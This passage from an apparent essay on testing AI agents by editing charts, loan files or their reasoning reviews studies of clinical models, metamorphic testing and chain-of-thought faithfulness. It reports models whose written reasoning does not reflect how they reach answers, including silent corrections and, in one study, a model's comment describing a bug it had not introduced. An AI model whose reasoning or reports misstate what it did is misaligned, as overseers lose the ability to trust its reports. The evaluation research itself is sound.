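*Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) explains that recognising equivalent mutants amounts to deciding whether two programs behave identically, which is known to be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can do it in every case. For example, one program might run a long calculation and then approve a loan, while its mutant runs the same calculation and then declines the loan. The two behave differently if the calculation finishes and identically if it runs forever. A procedure that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given calculation will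 finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

In practice, many cases are easy to judge. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plants privacy bugs in Meta's code. The researchers checked by hand 381 altered versions of the code, called mutants, that had passed the existing tests. They found that 137 (36%) were equivalent to the original, and only 10 of the 381 took noticeably longer to think through. In 93 mutants, the model had only added comments, which computers ignore. One comment described a bug that the model had not introduced.

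A second language model, used to spot equivalent mutants, found fewer than half of them. When the researchers added a step that removed comments and discarded identical code, the combined system found 96%. They attributed this to most of the mutants being either obviously different or obviously equivalent, rather than to great skill at comparing programs.

An evaluator who edits a loan file or a patient's chart can make the same mistake as the model that only added comments. If the edit changes the text but nothing relevant to the decision, an agent that keeps its conclusion is right. The parallel isn't exact, because the evaluator changes the input rather than the program, and Turing's proof doesn't cover edits to documents. But a long medical chart rarely comes with a reference rule as simple as the bank's, so the evaluator has to rely on judgement.

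Mutation testers also use two standards for what counts as a difference. Strong mutation testing requires the program's output to change, while weak mutation testing requires only that some intermediate value changes, even if that change never affects the output. A sub-threshold edit, such as the 10% cut in income, makes a difference by the weak standard but not by the strong one.

### A test on cancer patients' charts

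Turk's May 2026 study of clinical models shows that the quality of the edits can matter a lot. It uses 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Each case has a chart, typically about 80,000 characters long, and a list of treatments that expert oncologists agreed on over two rounds.

Turk designed 12 edits and, before running any model, specified which charts each edit applied to, how a script would change the text, how the recommendations should change and how to score them. The five types of edit reverse a biomarker (a tumour feature that guides the choice of drugs), add an earlier treatment that failed, delete mentions of biomarkers, add or remove surgery, or change the cancer's stage. For example, one edit replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative", after which a model should stop recommending trastuzumab and other drugs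 that target HER2.

A language-model judge compared the recommendations before and after each edit. It gave 0 if nothing relevant had changed, 0.5 if the model acknowledged the edit but left its recommendations alone, and 1 if the recommendations changed as specified. For some edits, a partial change also earned 0.5. If s(c, i) is the score for edit i on case c, and N is the number of such pairs, the Causal Sensitivity Score (CSS) is the average:

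CSS = (1/N) Σ s(c, i)

Turk compared it with an existing measure, the Consensus Match Score (CMS), which depends mainly on how many of the experts' treatments a model recommends for the unedited case. Avoiding treatments the experts rejected counts for 15% of the CMS, and the plausibility of extra suggestions counts for 5%.

Six models were each tested on 789 edited cases, and all six now have newer successors. The figures in brackets are the number of cases in each family.

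| Model | Biomarker reversed (129) | Earlier treatment failed (269) | Biomarker deleted (80) | Surgery added or removed (306) | Overall CSS | CMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.496 | 0.868 | 0.225 | 0.172 | 0.473 | 0.480 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.294 | 0.142 | 0.439 | 0.548 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.316 | 0.119 | 0.432 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.779 | 0.406 | 0.082 | 0.427 | 0.610 |
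| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.415 | 0.766 | 0.269 | 0.083 | 0.394 | 0.575 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.326 | 0.582 | 0.394 | 0.039 | 0.309 | 0.575 |

The table omits the edits to the stage of the cancer because there were only five, too few for Turk to draw any conclusion.

The models usually responded when a treatment had failed, so they could clearly use new facts in a chart. But they hardly ever responded as specified when the surgery changed. Turk calls this a universal safety blind spot, because much of a cancer patient's treatment depends on whether surgeons have already removed the tumour.

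Turk also reports that the two measures rank the models in "nearly opposite orders", but the correlation between the rankings is −0.49, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. All six models changed rank, and Grok came last on the Consensus Match Score and first on the Causal Sensitivity Score. With only six models, unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero 36% of the time (p = 0.36), so Turk treats the pattern as descriptive.

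The surgery edits also account for most of that correlation. They make up 39% of the edited cases, and recalculating the overall scores from the other four families shrinks the correlation with the Consensus Match Score to about −0.03. Grok still comes first and GPT-5.4 last, but no sign of a reversal remains. The finding therefore depends on whether the surgery edits were sound.

In a further experiment, the models worked as agents. Each could use a tool to open any of ten chart sections instead of receiving the whole chart, and Turk applied the surgery edits to the underlying chart. Five of the six models scored higher than before, on up to 100 edited cases each. Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 0.07 to 0.27, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05 even though it opened much the same sections as the others.

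Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 had the information and failed to respond to it, but acknowledges that this isn't proven. Besides a different tool, the agents had a different prompt and saw at most 8 kilobytes of each section. Full marks were still rare, at 0% to 14% of runs depending on the model. Between 10% and 36% of runs earned half marks, mostly for noticing the edit without acting on it.

### How a correct response could score zero

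Turk names three ways a model could respond correctly and still score zero. The most basic is that the edit may not matter clinically. The script searched for patterns in the text, so it could change only a remark about a relative's tumour, for example. Turk left out 73 edits in which the script had changed nothing, but didn't check how many of the rest changed only the wording.

Other parts of the chart may also contradict the edit. The script might delete the record of an operation while notes from later visits still describe the patient as "post-op". A careful reader would conclude that the patient had the operation and the record was lost. But under the scoring rule, the model should plan treatment as if there had been no surgery. Even without the later notes, a missing record is weak evidence that an operation never happened, so this edit is closer to a withdrawal edit than to a decisive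 one.

The remaining problem is that some of the edited charts describe impossible patients. One edit adds surgery meant to cure the cancer, and the script sometimes added it to the charts of patients whose cancer had already spread, when such surgery would make no sense. Three medical professionals reviewed a sample of 100 results. For 29 of the 49 surgery cases, at least one reviewer flagged the result as medically incoherent.

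These errors would matter more if developers trained models on the score, which Turk proposes as a possible use. A model would then earn rewards for accepting a contradictory chart and lose them for questioning it.

### Whether the failure persists in the coherent cases

Turk replies that the surgery failure persists even in the 20 coherent cases alone. The models earned 2 of a possible 20 points on those cases, whether the judge or the medical professionals scored them.

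That is enough to show that impossible patients don't explain all of the low scores. If the models really updated correctly in half of such cases, and the cases were independent, they would score this low far less than 1% of the time. A rough calculation on the full set supports this. If 29 in 49 of all the surgery edits were incoherent, a perfect model that rejected them all would still score about 0.41, whereas the best model scored 0.172.

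The 20 cases can't support anything more precise, however. The judge split its two points among GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5 and Grok, while the medical professionals gave both of theirs to Grok. On its five coherent cases, Grok therefore scored 0.40 from the professionals but only 0.10 from the judge. Sonnet 4.6 had only one coherent case.

The same disagreement appears across the whole sample of surgery cases. The judge's average was 0.10 and the professionals' was 0.09, but they agreed only weakly on individual cases, with a kappa of 0.16 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The data are therefore a poor guide to which responses were good, though the judge wasn't necessarily guessing, since kappa tends to be low when almost every score is zero. Turk accepts this and asks readers to treat the results as averages rather than verdicts on single cases.

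An edit can also be flawed even when the resulting patient is coherent. The professionals flagged medical incoherence, and Turk leaves the search for meaningless edits and contradictory charts to future work. Some of the 20 charts could still have said "post-op" after the edit removed the operation from the record.

Turk also wrote the edits and the scoring rules alone, and no independent clinician had vetted them. The medical professionals scored the responses on Turk's scale, so their averages are evidence that the judge applied the scale reasonably, but not that an oncologist would expect the changes Turk specified. Turk had Opus 4.7 rescore all the responses, and the ranking of the models didn't change. But this is the kind of agreement that Wimsatt warned about, because both judges relied on the same edits and rules, so a defective edit would have distorted both sets of scores.

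The surgery result is therefore good reason to suspect a real weakness, but it is a poor measure of how large that weakness is. Turk planned to stop applying the edits that add surgery to patients whose cancer had spread, and to give half marks to a model that keeps its recommendations and explains that the new chart makes no medical sense. That response may be the best one available, so even half marks seem harsh.

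Evaluators can do better than this when the answer can be calculated, as Zhang and Li did with their reversals. To defend most of the old answers that the Claude agents kept in those reversals, someone who holds the second view would have to argue that the agents had good reason to distrust the data.

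## The view that the analysis must be inspected as well as the conclusion

After the 10% fall in income, Memos A and B both approve the loan and differ only in the ratio. People who hold the third view think this situation is common, because many changes to a loan file are too small to reverse the decision.

But the analysis behind the conclusion contains several numbers, and the evaluator can work out beforehand how each should respond to an edit.

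Checking the numbers also helps when the conclusion is wrong. Suppose three agents approve the loan after the 40% cut. One still reports a ratio of 2.0, another makes an arithmetic slip and reports 1.4, and the third reports 1.2 and approves anyway. The first view treats these as identical failures, even though a calculator would fix the second agent's error but not the third's.

### Predicting what should move

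Before running the agent, the evaluator uses the reference rule to fill in a table like this one.

| Quantity | Original file | Income cut by 10% | Income cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $500,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly debt payments | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Margin over 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Further fall in income the loan can absorb | 37.5% | 30.6% | None |

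If c is the fraction of income the evaluator removes, the ratio is 2.0(1 − c) and the margin is 2.0(1 − c) − 1.25. The last row equals 1 − 1.25/ratio.

The payments should stay the same, so an agent that changes every number is also wrong. The last row helps expose a template because 30.6% appears nowhere in the file. An awkward cut also helps, because an agent might guess 1.8 but is unlikely to guess the 1.748 that follows from an income of $437,000.

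Stated confidence is harder to predict. The agent's confidence should change only if the income figure could be wrong, because if the figure is certain, the bank's rule supports approval as firmly at a ratio of 1.8 as at 2.0. Suppose the true income follows a normal distribution around the stated figure, with a standard deviation of $75,000. The probability that the true ratio is at least 1.25 is then 99.4% for the original file, 96.7% after the 10% cut and 43% after the 40% cut. A drop of less than three points is too small to look for in an agent's memo, so confidence is a useful check only for changes that bring the ratio close to the minimum or below it.

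### Scoring the steps separately

The evaluator can then check whether the memo quotes the new income, whether it gives the right new ratio, and whether its conclusion follows from the ratio it gives. If only the quoted income has changed, the agent has copied in the new figure without updating the analysis.

| Memo after the 40% cut | Quotes the new income | Recomputes the ratio | Conclusion fits its own ratio | Conclusion is correct |
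|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000, ratio 2.0, approve | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| $300,000, ratio 1.4, approve | Yes | No (slip) | Yes | No |
| $300,000, ratio 1.2, approve | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $300,000, ratio 1.2, decline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth column is a weak test of whether the agent used its ratio, and it is even weaker after the 10% cut, because approval fits both 2.0 and 1.8. When an edit doesn't move the ratio across the threshold, an evaluator can therefore score whether the agent recomputed the ratio, but can't learn much about whether the agent used it. Even a memo with "1.2, decline" may come from an agent that decided to decline before it wrote the ratio. To test use directly, the evaluator has to change the ratio itself and see whether the conclusion changes accordingly.

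*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on twelve open models. In each task, the model writes down an intermediate result and a fixed rule turns it into a decision. In one, the model grades a chemistry student's answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the items' weights determine the grade. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. Because the rule was fixed, each edit had exactly one correct grade.

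Let m be the model's own intermediate result and y its decision, let m* and y* be the edited result and the decision that follows it, and let C be the fixed rule. The two main measures are

F_ID = share of cases in which C(m) = y

F_Strong = share of cases in which C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

For a loan memo, the first measure checks that an agent that wrote 2.0 also approved the loan. The second also requires the agent to decline the loan when the evaluator replaces the 2.0 with 1.2.

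The models averaged 63% on the first measure and 46% on the second in the grading task, and 70% and 46% in a fact-checking task. So a decision that fits its accompanying analysis often doesn't depend on it.

But some of the apparent failures may be good judgement. In a third task, the model recorded the steps of a short computer program and then gave its output. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, scored 74% on the first measure and only 16% on the second. The researchers had altered a value in the record but left the program in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the output from the program. Where the edit introduced an error, such a model lost marks for giving the program's actual output.

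Somov and colleagues also had some of the models pass the intermediate result to a tool that applied the rule. The gap between the two measures then fell below three percentage points in most cases. They conclude that much of the original gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule, such as adding up the rubric weights. That is plausible, but the tool also prevents a model from overruling the rubric. Either way, it would be sensible for the bank to have a program compare the ratio with 1.25. The percentages are a poor guide to current agents, since most of the models were small and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode.

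### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied a similar test to an agent's free-form reasoning. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first answered a question step by step. Khanzadeh then replaced the first step with one that contradicted it and had the agent regenerate the later steps and the answer. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity S of the original answer a and the new answer a* on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

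φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A φ near 0 means the answer hardly changed. If the similarity exceeds a threshold and the contradiction was strong enough, Khanzadeh counts a violation and concludes that the written reasoning did not cause the answer.

| Type of question | Average φ | Average similarity | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 0.970 | 96% |
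| Mathematics | 0.329 | 0.671 | 20% |

It isn't clear how many cases these figures rest on. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but also an audit of 30 distinct traces, 76.7% of which had violations. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

A more basic problem with this test is that a good agent should often keep its answer. In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached nearly the same answer (a similarity of 0.97). The premise was false, so the agent was right to recover from it. Khanzadeh acknowledges that agents often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back. He considers this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness, the match between an agent's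 stated reasoning and what drives its answer.

That conclusion doesn't follow. If an agent rejects the false premise in its second step and then reasons to the right answer, the new reasoning may have produced that answer. The test shows only that the agent reached the same answer after one step was changed and it had a chance to correct the error, not that it would reach that answer without any reasoning.

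The score also has the opposite fault. An agent that replied with nonsense after the alteration would get a φ near 1, because the formula doesn't check whether the new answer follows from the altered step. The fixed rules in *Breaking the Chain* avoid this problem.

### Models that recover from altered steps

A much larger experiment strengthens the case for error correction. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open models trained to reason at length before answering. The test used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved.

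The researchers interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as paraphrasing the reasoning so far. Others inserted noise, such as a Wikipedia paragraph, or a deliberate error, such as a false mathematical fact. The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

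Most models were robust nearly every time. They had more trouble with early changes than with late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Many recoveries were visible in the text. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt usually made up about 15% of sentences. Their share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

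The paraphrase had the opposite effect. It removed most of the doubt from the existing reasoning, the models continued in the same confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. An evaluator who rewrites an agent's reasoning can therefore change the agent's answer without changing the content of the reasoning.

The evidence that doubt itself causes recovery is weaker. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" straight after the change raised the share of robust cases by about 20 percentage points when the change was an unrelated line of reasoning inserted early on. For the other six kinds of change, the average rise was never much more than three points, though most models had little room to improve.

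Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so their results don't show how often models recover on problems at the edge of their ability. But the results are enough to undermine Khanzadeh's reading. The φ score doesn't distinguish a model that says "Wait", finds the planted error and returns to its original answer from one that never read the altered step.

### Separating correction from indifference

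An evaluator can tell a correctly unchanged conclusion from a templated one by altering the agent's reasoning in one run and the file in another. In the loan example, the evaluator first changes the ratio in the agent's reasoning from 2.0 to 1.2 and leaves the file alone. In the second run, the evaluator cuts the income in the file by 40% and has the agent start again.

| Agent | Ratio altered in the reasoning only | Income cut in the file |
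|---|---|---|
| Checks its reasoning against the file | Approve | Decline |
| Follows its reasoning without checking | Decline | Decline |
| Approves from a template | Approve | Approve |

Project Ariadne has an equivalent of only the middle column, where the careful agent and the templated one give the same answer, and not of the last column, where they can be told apart.

An answer may also stay unchanged because the agent never needed the altered step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped how the steps in models' reasoning depend on one another and found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer. Many were in lines of reasoning that the model had abandoned. An evaluator should therefore alter a step that the conclusion depends on, such as the ratio.

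It also helps to control whether the agent can find the right value again. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in models' solutions to mathematics word problems and separated recoveries in which the model pointed out the error from silent ones. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Explicit recoveries depended strongly on this evidence, and silent ones much less. This is consistent with explicit recoveries being real corrections and some silent ones having some other source. However, the models are now very old, and only GPT-4 was tested in this way.

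For the bank, this means altering the ratio and then, in some runs, hiding the income and payments from the agent. If the agent still approves at 1.2, it can't have corrected the ratio from the file, so its approval must be based on something else.

### How agents treat the evidence they collect

The tests described so far change an agent's material and observe the result. An evaluator can also read the analysis in ordinary runs and check whether the agent used what it found. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues did this on a large scale in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026).

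They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a well-defined procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the parts of each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and then draw links between them. Everything a tool returned counted as evidence. They counted evidence as ignored if it had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis, and a belief as revised if evidence against one hypothesis led the agent to a new one. This part of the study covered 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

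| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| Revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one example, an agent trying to identify a molecule asked a tool for compounds with the right formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one after another without using the list to narrow them down. An evaluator who saw only the final answer would not know that the tool had already given the agent the correct compound.

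The 68% figure is much less alarming than it sounds, because a run counts if the agent leaves a single tool output unused, and competent scientists also ignore plenty of routine output. Agents left output unused most often in the procedural tasks (82% of runs), where they generally did best, and least often in the tasks that required hypotheses (60%). The labelling method probably inflates the figure too. The researchers told the labelling model to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence without a link counts as ignored. The model also read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a use that came much later.

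Experts checked 25 of the labelled runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links. This suggests that the links the model drew are mostly right, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model missed any.

The 26% also needs care because it is a percentage of all runs, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right or nothing contradicted it. Science News reports it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output. A more direct sign of failure is a contradiction that the agent never resolved, which occurred in 23% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% with GPT-4o and 8% with GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's details also conflict in places. The appendix text gives a revision rate of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the table it cites gives 41%, which fits the overall figure better.

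In a separate experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run before letting the agent continue. When they replayed nearly all of a failed run in the two chemical identification tasks, the success rate fell to 12% or less. These agents did not ignore the earlier steps, contrary to what Khanzadeh's account would suggest. But the replay also repeated the earlier run's experiments, so agents in the ion task may have failed partly because they had little sample left.

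### What a written analysis can miss

Inspecting the analysis works only if the text reflects what the model did, and sometimes it doesn't. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning about school mathematics problems. In one case, the error led the reasoning to a result of $20, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18 without mentioning a mistake. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did this in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%.

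The researchers considered whether the models had memorised the answers, or had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh. But the pattern persisted on new, unpublished problems, and also when the researchers hid the question so the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. They take this as evidence of hidden error correction. Whatever the mechanism, someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong answer.

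Such silent corrections seem to be rare when nobody plants an error. On unaltered problems, Phan and colleagues found wrong reasoning followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections in models' ordinary reasoning and could attribute all those it found to the models probably having seen the questions in training. These results are encouraging for an evaluator who edits the loan file but not the agent's reasoning. However, agreement between the reasoning and the answer doesn't establish that one caused the other, as the drop from F_ID to F_Strong showed.

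An agent may also compute the ratio and leave it out of the memo. The evaluator can check for the calculation in the agent's log, which is less likely to change how the agent works than asking for the ratio in every prompt. When Somov and colleagues asked models to write an intermediate result for questions about tables, average accuracy rose from 41% to 49%. An agent that recomputes the ratio when asked may not do so in the bank's ordinary work.

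Even a correct ratio shows only that the agent redid the division. The agent might have approved the loan whatever the result, so the evaluator still needs to try an edit that should change the conclusion.

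## Choosing changes whose correct effect is known

To test an agent with such an edit, the evaluator has to know beforehand how the agent should respond. The bank's rule makes this easy, but most work people give agents has no such rule, and the three views differ partly over whether anyone can still predict the correct response. Supporters of the first view need a reliable prediction before they can call an unchanged conclusion a failure. Supporters of the second doubt that evaluators often have one, and supporters of the third also want predictions for the intermediate numbers.

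### Comparing answers with each other

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. They use the word "oracle" for anything that can verify whether a result is correct. Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, describe the oracle problem as having no oracle, or having one that takes too many resources to use. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around it. The tester takes a test that seems to have gone well, changes its input in a way that should affect the output predictably, and runs the program again.

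*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) uses squaring as an example. A tester may not know the square of 7,391 but knows that −7,391 has the same square. If the program gives different results for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong.

The general form is a metamorphic relation, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define as an implication. For two inputs it is

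R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program or model, R_in is a relation between the inputs, and R_out is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For squaring, R_in is x₂ = −x₁ and R_out is f(x₂) = f(x₁).

The method also works for the loan file, even if the accounts are too complicated for the evaluator to work out the income. Halving the debt payments should double the ratio, whatever it was, so an agent that reports the same ratio for both versions has made at least one mistake.

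Correct work must satisfy the relation, but satisfying it doesn't prove the work is correct. A program that answers 0 for every number satisfies the squaring relation, just as an agent that approves every loan keeps its conclusion after every null edit.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied similar ideas to language models with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests change something that shouldn't affect the output, such as the place names in a text that a model is judging as positive or negative. In a directional test, *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the label should change in a certain way. For instance, adding a positive sentence to a film review should make the model's rating more positive. CheckList also includes simple examples with known answers. In a user study, people who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times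 as many bugs as those without it.

### How often the prediction is wrong

Unlike the squaring relation, relations about language usually have exceptions. To find out how much this matters, Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on three models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. They examined more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged that 62% were real errors and the rest were false alarms. Earlier studies of language software reported false-alarm rates from zero to 57%.

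The most common cause was an edit that changed too much or too little. In one test, an edit that should have added a harmless spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. When an edit changes too little, the tester expects a different answer, and the model fails the test for rightly giving the same one. Evaluators run this risk when they make a decisive edit.

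Rerunning a test doesn't reveal a bad edit. Cho and colleagues repeated each failed test until they had ten runs of it. Of the real errors, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense because the bad edit is present in every run, while a model's mistakes can vary between runs. The three models are old, but newer ones won't necessarily lower the false-alarm rate, which was similar for all three and depends mostly on the tester's work.

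Changing only a file's format should not change a system's decision, since the content stays the same. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four document-processing systems the same material in four formats, such as plain text and CSV, a simple table format. Across 48,000 runs on four tasks, the decision differed between formats in 41% of cases. Decisions also varied a lot between repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these differences. The evidence that the systems cited shifted significantly in 25% of cases. In over a third of those, the decision stayed the same, so an evaluator who compared only decisions would have missed the shift.

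When agents act rather than write, the evaluator can compare what they did. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) passes a travel agent if the right passenger ends up with a confirmed reservation, however the agent words its reply. When Gupta rephrased the tasks and added distractions and corrections, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gupta used only 20 tasks and gives no false-alarm rate. Some of the edits, especially the corrections, could have made a task harder or changed what the agent was supposed to do.

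Experts can check whether an edit is irrelevant by doing the edited task themselves. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description in medical cases. Physicians and models then decided whether each patient could stay at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions, the physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0.

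The researchers selected cases in which the physicians' recommendations were stable, which partly explains that stability but not the models' losses. But as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged recommendation doesn't establish that two versions are clinically equivalent. A more anxious message might give a doctor an extra reason to see a patient who needed a visit anyway. Comparing physicians' recommendations can catch a decisive edit that the evaluator mistook for a null one, but it can easily miss a sub-threshold edit, which affects the reasons for a recommendation without changing it.

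### What each kind of edit can establish

The four kinds of edit from the loan example need a fifth, the exact transformation, which changes the correct answer by a known formula even if nobody knows the answer.

| Kind of edit | Correct conclusion | Derived quantities | Meaning of an unchanged conclusion | How the edit can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | The same | The same | This detail doesn't sway the agent, but a template would pass too | The detail carries information |
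| Sub-threshold | The same | Move by a predicted amount | Very little until the evaluator checks the quantities | The tipping point is closer than the evaluator thinks |
| Decisive | A specific new one | Move past the threshold | A missed change, if the edit is sound and chance is ruled out | Other evidence still supports the old conclusion |
| Withdrawal | The file cannot settle it | Impossible to calculate | The agent relied on something else | The evidence survives elsewhere in the file |
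| Exact transformation | Follows from the old one by a formula | Follow by a formula | Right after a change of units, wrong after a swap of labels | The evaluator transforms some figures and misses others |

The safest null edits change only the order or names of things that the reference rule ignores, as Zhang and Li's did. But even reordering can give the agent new information. For example, if the bank treats the first tenant on the list as the main one, moving that tenant down does so.

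**Sub-threshold edits.** The same edit can be null for one task and sub-threshold for another. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". A model that labels reviews positive, neutral or negative should give both the same label. But Cho and colleagues note that changing "great" to "superb" may raise a sentiment score. An evaluator who required identical scores would therefore penalize a model for scoring the stronger word higher.

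When an edit is meant to change the conclusion, the evaluator should specify the new conclusion, not just require a different one. Many of the relations that Cho and colleagues collected require only that the output be different, so a model could pass by giving any other answer. Zhang and Li specified the new conclusion for every reversal, including those they made by removing some of the cells of one type.

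A decisive edit should also leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the evaluator cuts income by removing a tenant, the property also has more empty space, and an agent might decline because of the vacancy without recalculating the ratio. The conclusion would be right, but the evaluator would learn little about whether the agent used the income.

A withdrawal edit that deletes the income figures isn't enough if the agent can still calculate the income by adding up the rents. The bank may also have a policy for incomplete files. If the policy is to decline them, "decline" is the correct conclusion, and the evaluator should not expect the agent to say that the file has too little information to decide.

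Shuffling the data also removes evidence, but the correct response can be different. In two synthetic genetics problems, Zhang and Li broke the link between genes and traits by shuffling one of them among the individuals. The Claude agents fitted a model and reported an effect near zero, and never reported that the data could not support an answer. Zhang and Li count this as failing to flag the missing evidence, but it looks reasonable, because an analyst who didn't know about the shuffle would have a complete dataset that showed no effect.

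The agent also needs a way to give the right answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents never chose it on the original data, but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and 6% of reversal runs, so they evidently weren't using it as a safe default.

**Exact transformations.** Suppose the evaluator converts the loan file from dollars to pounds at 0.80 pounds to the dollar. Income becomes £400,000 and payments £200,000, so the ratio is still 2.0 and the agent should still approve. The bank's rule limits yearly payments to income divided by 1.25, so the largest payment the income could support should change from $400,000 to £320,000. If the evaluator forgets to convert the payments, the ratio drops to 1.6, still above 1.25, and the edit accidentally becomes a sub-threshold one.

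Swapping labels should change the answer in a known way. If the file compares two properties and the evaluator swaps their names throughout, an agent that recommended the first should now recommend the second.

One of Zhang and Li's problems uses a less obvious transformation. The agent estimates how strongly a genetic variant affects a gene's activity. Each person has g copies of the variant, where g is 0, 1 or 2, and a simple model of the activity y is

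y = α + βg

Now recode the data to count the other version of the gene, so that h = 2 − g. Substituting g = 2 − h gives

y = (α + 2β) − βh

The estimated effect should therefore keep its size and reverse its sign, whatever the true value of β. The Biomni agent's estimate went from −0.38 to +0.25. The sign reversed as it should, but the size changed, and we can't tell from one run of each version whether the agent mishandled the recoding or did a slightly different analysis the second time.

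Exact transformations remain useful when the agent usually gets the answer wrong, as on the synthetic genetics problems. But two wrong answers can satisfy the relation. In about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the model's answers satisfied the relation even though its original answer was wrong.

### Building an edit and checking it

Zhang and Li's files show how much work a trustworthy edit takes. An evaluator could follow the same steps for the loan file.

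1. **Fix the reference rule.** For the question about which gene marks endothelial cells, Zhang and Li took each candidate gene's average activity in those cells and subtracted its average in all other cells. The gene with the largest difference was the correct answer. They chose this calculation before running the agents. The bank's rule must be equally definite, including whether management fees count as a cost.

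2. **Edit every copy of the fact.** A single-cell data file can hold the same measurements in several forms, including processed values and raw counts, and Zhang and Li changed all of them. In a loan file, income may appear in the accounts, the summary, the covering letter and the stored totals of a spreadsheet.

3. **Recompute the rule on the edited files.** The evaluator should calculate from what the agent will actually open, since the planned figures may not have reached every file. Zhang and Li accepted a version only if the calculation gave the intended result on every file and on the raw counts.

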